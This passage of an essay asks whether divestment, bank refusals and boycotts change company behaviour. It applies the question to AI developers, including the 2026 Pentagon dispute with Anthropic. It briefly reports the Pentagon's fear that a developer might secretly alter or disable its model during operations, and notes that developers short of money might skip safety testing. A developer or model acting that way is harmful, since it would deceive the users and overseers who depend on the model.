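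The funds owned an average of 0.27 percent of each company, less than a fifth of the Norwegian fund's typical stake. They preferred companies that already behaved well, and did not seek out companies that had recently improved unless the improvement put them among the best. A badly behaved company could therefore make real progress without attracting their money, just as it could if an exclusion threshold were set far above its grade.

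These results are compatible with the study of scandals. A company in the news over a toxic spill has a specific problem to fix and shareholders who may sell their shares because of it, while responsible funds mostly own companies with less to fix. Both findings suggest that an investor in AI would do better to make a specific demand of a developer that falls short than to buy more shares in the one with the best grade.

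### Makers of cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Making these weapons was among the Norwegian fund's first grounds for exclusion. Berle and colleagues list five companies that the fund readmitted after they stopped production: General Dynamics, L3 Communications and Raytheon of the United States, Hanwha of South Korea and Thales of France. These exits are weaker evidence that exclusion works than they first appear, because two other pressures were also pushing companies to stop.

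A 2008 treaty bans the production, use and transfer of cluster munitions in the countries that join it. France joined, so Thales would have had to give up production there even if no investor had excluded it. The United States and South Korea did not join, so the other four companies had no such obligation. But the treaty could still hurt them, because more than 100 countries had promised not to buy their cluster munitions.

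These causes are difficult to separate in the case of the American company Textron. The Norwegian fund had excluded it by early 2009, but Textron kept making cluster munitions for more than seven years afterward. When it announced in 2016 that it would stop, it cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for sales abroad. Investors' objections may have made the decision easier, and campaigns against investment in these weapons may have added to the political pressure. But the timing and the company's explanation suggest that losing customers mattered more than losing shareholders.

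A maker would be much better evidence that exclusion works if it stopped production soon after being excluded, had plenty of orders, and was based in a country outside the treaty. Textron met only one of these three conditions.

Ending production of cluster munitions does not always get a company back into the fund either. The Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria* reports that in 2025 the council recommended keeping one company excluded, but changing the reason from cluster munitions to nuclear weapons. A company that makes both weapons therefore gains nothing from the fund by giving up only one.

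## Lending: what happened when banks refused

A bank's refusal to lend can hurt a company more than a shareholder's decision to sell, because the company has to repay its loan when it falls due and find another lender, whereas it keeps the money it raised when it first sold the shares. Some of the best evidence that refusal changes what companies do comes from bank lending to the coal industry. But coal power plants closed or ran less rather than running more cleanly, and other refusals by banks achieved even less.

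### Why a bank is hard to replace

A bank that has lent to a coal mining company for ten years knows how much the coal costs to dig and how the managers coped with the last slump. A new lender has to learn this, and may wonder why the old one left. The company also has fewer potential lenders than potential shareholders, because few banks can lend hundreds of millions of dollars for a mine, and many lend mainly in their own region.

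Coal companies depend heavily on these lenders because mines and power plants cost a lot to build and take decades to pay for themselves. Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, studied coal because of this dependence, which should make any effect of refusing credit visible. The results are therefore close to a best case for refusing credit, and a similar refusal would probably do less in an industry that borrows less.

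The American coal company CONSOL Energy, one of Green and Vallee's examples, had a $400 million credit line from 14 banks. When it renewed the line, nine banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America, left and withdrew $282 million. Four of the remaining banks lent more and five new ones joined, which replaced $142 million. In the formula from the start, the refusers' share *s* was 70 percent and the replaced fraction *r* was about half, so CONSOL had 35 percent less credit after the renewal. The new banks contributed between $5 million and $35 million each, so the company needed several of them to replace one or two large banks.

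### Scoring the banks' coal policies

Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks published policies on coal, but the policies banned very different things. The Japanese bank MUFG banned financing only for new coal power plants and projects that mine coal by removing mountaintops. The British bank Barclays also refused to finance expansions and other new mines. In addition, it set an exclusion threshold, refusing from 2020 to lend to companies that got more than 50 percent of their revenue from coal. The threshold fell to 30 percent in 2025 and will fall to 10 percent in 2030.

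To compare such rules, Green and Vallee listed 14 possible deals, such as a loan to build a power plant for an existing customer or a general loan to a mining company. A bank's score is the share of these deals that its policy bans. MUFG scores 0.14, or two deals out of 14, while Barclays scores 0.93 at its strictest.

Of the banks with a policy, 96 percent would at some point refuse a new customer that wanted to build a coal power plant. Only 30 percent would ever refuse a general loan to an existing mining customer that got at least a fifth of its revenue from coal. Banks evidently found it easier to turn away new business than to give up business they already had.

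Still, the banks with policies had previously supplied about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt, and they mostly did what they had promised. After 2015, banks whose policies were stricter by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between banks, reduced their coal financing by a further 19 to 24 percent. That financing includes loans and bonds that the banks helped coal companies sell to investors.

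### Separating the refusal from coal's decline

Coal was already declining in many countries, so lending could have fallen because coal companies wanted to borrow less. Green and Vallee dealt with this partly by comparing different banks' lending to the same company in the same year. The banks with strict policies lent less. A fall in the company's need for money cannot explain that difference, because the need was the same whichever bank it asked.

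Each company also received an exposure score, based on the banks that had financed it from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. A company that raised half its debt through a bank whose policy later scored 0.9, and half through a bank that never adopted one, has an exposure of 0.45. A company that used only the second bank has an exposure of zero. A mining company choosing a bank in 2010 could hardly have known what that bank's coal policy would be a decade later.

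Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country, which faced much the same climate laws and fuel prices. Their evidence is therefore considerably stronger than that from the study of Norway's exclusions, which found lower emissions afterward by comparing coal companies with companies in other industries. Their results could still be misleading if the banks that later adopted strict policies happened to serve the weaker coal companies. But the more exposed companies' borrowing was not growing more slowly before the policies, and their power plants were not closing sooner before 2015.

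The study covered 486 companies that together produce about three quarters of the world's coal. In the January 2024 draft, a company with one standard deviation more exposure raised about 20 percent less debt a year. The reduction was roughly a third for small companies and for those that depended most on coal, but there was no clear effect on large or diversified ones. By September 2024 Green and Vallee had lowered the overall estimate to about 15 percent.

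Exposed companies were less likely to raise any debt in a given year, but when they did, the amount was not clearly smaller. They did not make up the loss by finding new banks or selling more shares. Lenders other than banks provided slightly more money, but not nearly enough to fill the gap.

### What happened to the power plants

After 2015, a coal power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year. If two in every hundred plants would otherwise have closed, nearly three would close at that higher rate. Plants owned by small companies were the most affected.

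Green and Vallee had emissions data for 396 plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia. In September 2024, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered a plant's yearly emissions by about 9 percent of their 2014 level. Some plants closed, and others apparently ran for fewer hours. But Green and Vallee found no change in carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide a plant emits per unit of output.

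So the refusals changed how much coal power companies produced, but not how they produced it. Neither this study nor the other main studies of bank refusals measured whether companies operated more safely. The AI equivalent of closing a coal plant is training fewer models, not testing them better. That might satisfy an investor who wants less frontier AI, but this evidence gives an investor who wants outside testing before release little reason to expect it.

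The evidence that lost loans caused the closures is also weaker than it first appears. Borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, and Green and Vallee found no clear fall among power companies, even though the closures they studied were of power plants. They suggest that power companies could still borrow for other kinds of energy, and that some owners may have closed plants because they expected money for coal to become scarcer. Under either explanation, the banks would have helped cause the closures by changing owners' plans rather than by leaving them short of money.

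The published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies prevented 620 million tons of emissions, equal to the lifetime emissions of about 12 million gasoline cars. The January 2024 draft gave one billion tons for 2015 to 2021, but described its figures as an upper bound because they excluded emissions from whatever replaced the lost coal power. AI has a similar problem, since if a developer trains fewer models, its customers can move to rivals.

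The gains may also fade. Governments agreed to phase down coal at the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. Over the next three years, commercial banks provided more than $385 billion to the coal industry and their coal financing began to rise again, according to Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025).

### Refusals that other banks undid or that banks ignored

From 2013 to 2017, the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to drop companies in legal but controversial industries, including gun dealers, tobacco sellers, pornographers and online casinos. The campaign, called Operation Choke Point, was a good natural experiment because the targeted banks resembled other banks and had not lent unusually large amounts to these industries.

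*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,670 affected companies using confidential Federal Reserve data on loans above $1 million. The targeted banks cut credit to small and medium-sized companies by about 10 percent, and companies lost accounts with these banks nearly twice as often as before. But the companies started relationships with other banks 74 percent more often. On average, their total credit, profits and investment did not change.

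Small companies with heavy debts lost a modest amount of credit, and small companies in general had to accept shorter loans and pledge property as security more often. Large, profitable companies arranged more credit than before, apparently in case other banks dropped them later. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, explained the general result in the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* by saying that when one bank gives up business, "another bank steps in and takes advantage of that."

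Banks' policies on mountaintop removal, in which companies blast away the top of a mountain to reach the coal underneath, failed for a different reason. By 2011 eight of Wall Street's biggest banks had issued policies to limit their financing of it, according to BankTrack's *Wall Street turns its back on Mountaintop Removal coal mining* (2011). *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) examines loans by the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry from 2000 to 2020. It finds that the policies did not significantly reduce lending to these mining companies, make their loans more expensive, or lower their coal production. It concludes that many banks adopted the policies mainly to improve their environmental ratings. Banks under more public scrutiny were somewhat more likely to cut their lending.

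The wording of a policy can make it easy to keep. Wells Fargo said it would not lend to coal producers "engaged primarily in" mountaintop removal, so a company that did it as a sideline could still borrow. The bank noted that production from mines with permits for mountaintop removal fell by more than 70 percent between 2008 and 2016, while total US coal production fell by about 38 percent. Haushalter and colleagues found that the banks' policies made no meaningful difference, so the steeper decline at those mines is not evidence that the policies worked.

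### Less credit but no less pollution

A refusal can also reduce a company's borrowing without improving its conduct. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) studied 27 banks that made general climate commitments through the Science Based Targets initiative, which encourages companies to set emissions targets in line with climate science. Their sample had 2,216 companies from many industries, and like Green and Vallee, they used old lending relationships to identify which companies a bank's decision would affect.

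After banks made climate commitments, borrowers with emissions one standard deviation higher had about 10 percent less bank debt and 5.5 percent less debt overall. They did not make up the difference by borrowing elsewhere. The high emitters shrank and invested less, but their emissions did not fall, and they were no more likely to adopt climate targets of their own. Their profits rose, which suggests they dropped projects with low or distant returns instead of paying to pollute less.

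The firms' environmental ratings improved too, mainly because they disclosed and communicated more. Kacperczyk and Peydró regard this as consistent with greenwashing, or looking cleaner without being cleaner. The banks do not seem to have been persuaded by the better ratings, since they kept reducing their lending.

The results may differ from the coal study's because of what the banks refused. A strict coal policy rules out particular loans, such as one for a new coal plant. Many such policies make exceptions for companies with a plan to move away from coal, so a power company may still be able to borrow for a wind farm. Under a general climate commitment, a cement maker doesn't know what to change or whether changing would get it a loan. The studies also cover different periods, and Kacperczyk and Peydró's main sample ends in 2018, at most three and a half years after the first commitments.

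### When refusing credit can work

For a refusal of credit to reduce investment, it has to survive several steps. Besides the refusers' share *s* and the replaced fraction *r*, let *c* be the fraction of their lending that the refusing banks really stop, and *d* the share of investment that companies pay for by borrowing. Then:

**fall in investment ≈ *s* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *d***

Suppose that the refusing banks supply 60 percent of an industry's loans, as in coal, and stop half of that lending. If companies replace half of the loans they lose, they have 15 percent less credit. If borrowing pays for two thirds of their investment, investment falls by 10 percent.

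Because the terms multiply, a refusal can fail at any of these steps. The mountaintop policies failed because *c* was close to zero, and Operation Choke Point failed because *r* was close to one. A company that can pay for everything out of its profits has a *d* of zero, so it can ignore its banks.

How easily the banks that refuse can be replaced depends on how many refuse. When a tenth of banks refuse, the other nine tenths can easily take their customers, but when most refuse, the rest may not have enough money or expertise to replace them. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2023), an earlier draft of the paper, argues that the share of refusers needed is high for listed shares but can be fairly low for loans, because lenders are harder to replace. Even a refusal by every bank might not be enough, though, because other kinds of lender could step in.

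Large public companies are the hardest to pressure through lending. In *Banking on Carbon*, Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala (2024) studied companies facing new emissions limits under cap-and-trade laws, which require polluters to hold permits. Privately held companies with high emissions got shorter, more expensive loans and borrowed a larger share from lenders other than banks. Loan terms for publicly traded companies hardly changed.

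These findings suggest that banks would have little influence over a developer with as much cash as Anthropic. They would have more influence over a smaller company that borrows most of the cost of its data centers. Like a coal company, it would need a large sum up front and years to repay it.

Even when all the terms in the formula are favorable, the result is only less investment, and the company still chooses what to cut.

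### What a company cuts when money is short

In *Counterproductive sustainable investing*, Hartzmark and Shue measured how a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes. Polluting companies' impact got significantly worse when their capital became more expensive, while companies that were already green changed very little when theirs became cheaper. One likely reason is that polluting companies short of money often cut spending on cleaner equipment, which takes time to pay off, and keep running old plants that bring in cash today.

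They illustrate the problem with two imaginary companies, one brown and one green, that each have $35 billion in yearly sales. According to Evidence Investor, the brown company emits 1,309 tonnes of carbon per million dollars of sales and the green one emits five. That comes to about 46 million tonnes a year for the brown company and 175,000 for the green one. If the brown company cut its emissions by 1 percent, the reduction would be more than twice the green company's total emissions.

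In this example, a blanket refusal to invest in the brown company's industry raises total emissions by 83,720 tonnes if it opens a gap of one percentage point between the two companies' costs of capital. Conditional investment, which favors the cleaner companies within that industry, lowers emissions by 18,326 tonnes for the same gap. Both changes are less than 0.2 percent of the total, so their direction is more important than their size.

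This seems to conflict with the coal study, where emissions fell. But a coal power plant is unusual because its owner can do little to make it clean and may have to choose between running it and closing it. A steel or cement maker has more ways to keep producing while it puts off buying cleaner equipment. Also, a company that has to pay an extra percentage point of interest may run its old plant harder to cover it, while a company that cannot get a loan at all may be unable to keep the plant going.

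There is no similar study of AI developers. They could cut either training or safety work, but their costs give some idea of which they would cut first.

Cutting safety testing would save too little to cover a serious funding shortage. Anthropic's budget for research computing and infrastructure is about $19 billion a year. If it lost a tenth of that budget, scrapping the $50 million testing program from the earlier example would cover less than 3 percent of the gap. It would also have to cut back on training or on other research that uses a lot of computing power. A large enough shortage would almost certainly slow capability work, whatever its effect on safety.

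A smaller cash shortage could be worse for safety, because the delay caused by some precautions costs far more than the staff or computing power they need. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, delaying its release by a month for tests would cost about $270 million in sales, more than the testing program costs in five years. A developer that needed cash quickly would have a strong reason to release the model early, and could do so without dismissing any safety researchers.

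Developers would probably keep doing safety work that customers pay for. A business that lets an AI agent manage its files does not want the agent to delete them, so a developer that stops working on that problem loses sales. Developers could more easily postpone research on dangers that may appear only in much more capable models, and testing for rare disasters that would mostly harm people who are not customers. This work is more like the projects with distant returns that the companies in Kacperczyk and Peydró's study seem to have dropped. Laws that require certain tests would limit the cuts but would not protect voluntary safety work.

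A lender worried about this could make outside testing a condition of the loan. Banks already attach conditions to loans and can demand early repayment if a borrower breaks them, but a bank that has refused to lend can't do this.

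## Cases: customers and AI developers

Customers can also refuse a developer and name a condition for coming back. In one week of early 2026, two AI developers lost customers for opposite reasons. Some users deleted ChatGPT after its maker, OpenAI, agreed to supply the US military with AI for classified work. The US government stopped buying from Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. OpenAI tightened its contract within days, while Anthropic kept both limits.

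### What makes companies concede to a boycott

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, has studied how companies respond to boycotts, mainly using US campaigns from 1990 to 2005. Companies make some concession in about a quarter of the boycotts that get national media attention, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). That figure leaves out boycotts the national media ignored, and "some concession" may be much less than the campaign wanted. If one boycott in five got national media attention and the rest achieved nothing, the overall rate would be 5 percent.

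Lost sales do not seem to explain most of these concessions. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*. Boycott supporters often keep buying, which King attributed to "weak behavioral will" in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* Danye Wang of the University of Iowa reached a similar conclusion from store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. The University of Iowa's *consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* reports that consumer campaigns rarely succeeded and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

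Press coverage is a better predictor. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes market disruption, which makes it harder for a company to earn and use money, from mediated disruption, which damages its image through the press. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of coverage. King's model also predicts that a boycott has more influence over a company whose sales or reputation have recently fallen, and the data supported the model. A company that is already losing customers may therefore give in to a boycott even if it drives away few more.

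News coverage of a boycott can also cost shareholders money. The Kellogg School (2011) reported that a boycotted company's share price fell by nearly 1 percent for each day of national newspaper coverage. At that rate, five days of coverage would cost the owners of a $100 billion company almost $5 billion. But newspapers may write more about a boycott when the company has other troubles, and those troubles would lower its share price anyway.

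A company that mainly fears bad press can respond to a boycott with favorable publicity. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets made significantly more "prosocial claims", or public statements of commitment to good causes and values. These claims were meant to dilute the negative coverage. A boycotted AI developer's announcement of a new principle is therefore weak evidence of a change in conduct.

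### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's amendment

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit Anthropic later brought.

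Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei also argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though later ones might be.

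The table lists the main events of the next ten days. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The figure for app removals comes from Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), which uses data from the research company Sensor Tower.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He threatens to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply the military under the Defense Production Act. |
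| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses. |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the label and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon. |
| February 28 | OpenAI publishes extracts from its contract. US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadruple. |
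| March 2 | OpenAI announces new contract wording on surveillance. |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the designation letter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, emails Amodei that "we are very close here". |
| March 5 | Amodei announces that Anthropic will challenge the designation in court. |

The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

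### How many people left ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to stop using ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon deal and had other grievances. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an appeal with complaints about advertising in the product and $25 million spent by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The appeal gave a figure of over 700,000 participants, and a later comment under the post gave 1.2 million. By March 9 the reported figure was more than 2.5 million, and Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, described these as people who had deleted ChatGPT and switched to another model.

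These numbers are the campaign's own count of people who joined the boycott, some of whom may not have stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million left, ChatGPT would have lost at most about 1 percent of its hundreds of millions of users.

Lee's figures measure behavior, though only for a few days. US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on February 28 from the day before. The share of users who left may still have been small. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app each day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Over the four days to March 3, removals averaged three times their usual level, so the extra removals equaled about eight normal days' worth.

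The other figures suggest a real but limited loss. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but people may use the app less at weekends anyway. The number was only 2 percent lower than in the previous week. Website visits fell more, by 17 percent from a week earlier. Worldwide, daily app users rose by 3 percent on Monday.

Claude gained far more in proportion. Its US downloads rose by 37 percent on February 27 and by another 51 percent the next day, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude's would have doubled if less than 2 percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched.

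Lee's data end on March 3, too early to show whether the people who left stayed away. They also do not show how much revenue OpenAI lost, because removing an app from a phone does not cancel a paid subscription. OpenAI's later sales are not a good measure of the boycott's effect either, because they also depend on new models, prices and business contracts.

### Did the boycott cause the amendment?

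Criticism of some kind almost certainly caused the amendment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Michael about changing the contract after a widespread backlash over surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that Altman admitted the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI said it amended the contract to make its principles as clear as possible.

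The boycott's effect is much harder to isolate, because users, journalists, employees and a rival company all put pressure on OpenAI over the same three days. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a protest, according to Townhall, a conservative news site. If Broccardo and colleagues are right that companies find skilled workers harder to replace than customers, those signatures may have worried OpenAI more than the removals did.

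The content of the amendment also makes it less likely that the boycott caused it. On February 26 Amodei had objected that the government could lawfully buy personal data about Americans, and on March 2 OpenAI added a clause about commercially acquired data. OpenAI could not have learned from app deletions which clause to change, so it probably took the idea from critics who had read the contract or from Anthropic's public argument.

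The boycott may still have made the change more urgent. OpenAI can see cancellations long before anyone publishes an estimate, so its managers knew over the weekend that users were leaving. King's research suggests that a boycott works mainly by keeping a dispute in the news, and QuitGPT gave reporters a large and rising number to quote. On this evidence, the boycott was probably one of several contributing factors, and the other objections might have been enough to bring about the change without it. Internal messages from that weekend, or a similar contract that drew the same criticism but no boycott, would be better evidence.

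The amendment also required little of either side. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to the new clause, and OpenAI lost no sales. Even weak pressure can win a concession like that, so the episode is poor evidence that a boycott could make a developer delay a profitable model to test it.

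The surveillance clause did not win back all of OpenAI's critics. Removals of the app rose by another 8 percent on March 3, the day after the announcement, and the campaign's count kept growing. Many of the boycotters had objected to OpenAI for other reasons, such as advertising and political spending, which the clause did not address.

### What the new wording covers

The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes" and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but did not mention the purchase of personal data. The amendment prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

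This is a real improvement on paper, because a rule that permits every lawful use also permits surveillance that the law does not yet prohibit. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to dispute. Suppose an analyst uses the system to search purchased phone records for a foreign suspect and comes across 10,000 Americans who visited the same building. The Pentagon could argue that it never meant to track them. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a court might read as a promise only to obey those laws.

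The amendment did not change the terms on weapons, which bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI reads the contract as fixing the current rules in place even if the Pentagon later relaxes them. It also says its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies the models only through the cloud, while such weapons would need a model running on the device itself, and because it keeps control of its safety filters.

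The episode concerned only what one customer may do with OpenAI's models. The amendment changed OpenAI's safety conduct only in the narrow sense that it added a safeguard against one kind of misuse. It did not commit OpenAI to test its models more thoroughly, give outside experts earlier access or strengthen the safeguards for other users. It also remains a promise until somebody enforces it, and OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

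### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to loosen a developer's limits through its refusal. It mainly argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

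Michael made the security argument in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile company. He also objected that Anthropic had used the talks for publicity and wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, a call that a commander under attack could hardly wait for. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

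Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. It said it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. The District Court found this evidence unrebutted.

The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because it was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Hegseth's order to military contractors was a far bigger threat because it would have forced many other customers to join the refusal, raising *s* in the substitution formula (the refusers' share of Anthropic's sales). Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the dispute, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

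The government gave up much of this leverage in court. Its lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under the designation, contractors could also use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

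Anthropic made its concessions before the exclusion. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon partners already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The Pentagon had asked for this, so the prospect of losing the work may well have partly influenced Anthropic.

The exclusion did not change Anthropic's last two limits. Amodei (2026) reaffirmed both on March 5 in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had a replacement. Up to the August ruling, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always contained both bans.

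The inequality from the theory of thresholds helps explain why, because Anthropic could not count on readmission if it gave in. Trump had declared that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth had called the decision final. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. The judge took this as an admission that the company could not have escaped the exclusion by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic's managers already believed this at the time, they had nothing to gain by conceding. But Michael's email of March 4 suggested that a deal was still possible.

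Conceding would also have had drawbacks for Anthropic, which argued that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Its refusal was winning it customers. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28 percent on February 27 and by 25 percent the day after. Those sales were probably small compared with the contracts at risk, but they show that a refusal can attract new customers as well as drive away existing ones.

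The government also found Claude hard to do without. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using it. A developer has less reason to give in to a customer that returns before the dispute is over.

The Pentagon may have had more success with the rest of the industry. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, although it wrote that it shared Anthropic's two limits and that the government should not have applied the label. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems. If any of those companies permits a use that Anthropic forbids, the military could use that company's model instead, so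 Anthropic's limits would restrict only how it uses Claude.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. Lin said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

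In a final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the supply-chain designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. sided with the Pentagon on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, reasoning that a contained financial loss to one company mattered less than interference with military purchasing during an active conflict (decision quoted in MeriTalk). On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court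 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The courts disagreed about how much the Pentagon had to show. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The appeals court worried about what Anthropic might do earlier, while designing the model. It is technically possible for Anthropic to make a change at that stage that tests might miss, but this is true of every other AI company too. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than other black-box models, and that the government's case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

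On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on November 20, when Morse judged from three earlier cases that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

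Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. If Lin's ruling also stands, the government cannot use the broader ban to cut Anthropic off from those contractors' other business. A developer that insists on similar limits would then risk losing its defense work but not most of its other customers.

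## Cases: investors and AI developers

Investors have also avoided AI developers, but the best-documented cases have little to do with model safety. A Danish pension fund excluded the company that owns xAI over its voting structure, its treatment of workers and its share price. Norway suspended its oil fund's ethical rules because they might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government.

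### Why a Danish fund excluded SpaceX

AkademikerPension, which manages $25 billion, announced on May 29, 2026 that it would not own shares in SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The announcement came two weeks before SpaceX was to sell shares to the public. Reuters' *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation* (2026) summarizes the fund's reasons, and its formal exclusion decision, *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2026), gives them in full.

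AkademikerPension objected above all to Elon Musk's control of SpaceX. Musk would have 42.5 percent of the economic interest but 85.1 percent of the votes, and the arrangement is permanent. Nobody could dismiss him as chief executive without his consent, and shareholders would have to settle disputes by arbitration, which limits their ability to sue as a group. The fund also criticized working conditions. SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas had 4.3 injuries per 100 employees in 2024, six times the median for comparable space companies. The fund also thought the shares were overpriced, because it could not justify valuing the company above $1 trillion and SpaceX was expecting $1.8 trillion.

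AI comes up only in the description of what SpaceX does. The fund could also have objected to xAI's safety record, as others were already doing. According to a news report carried by the advocacy group Encode, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits had warned SpaceX's prospective investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI. At the time, xAI's latest grade in the *AI Safety Index* was a D.

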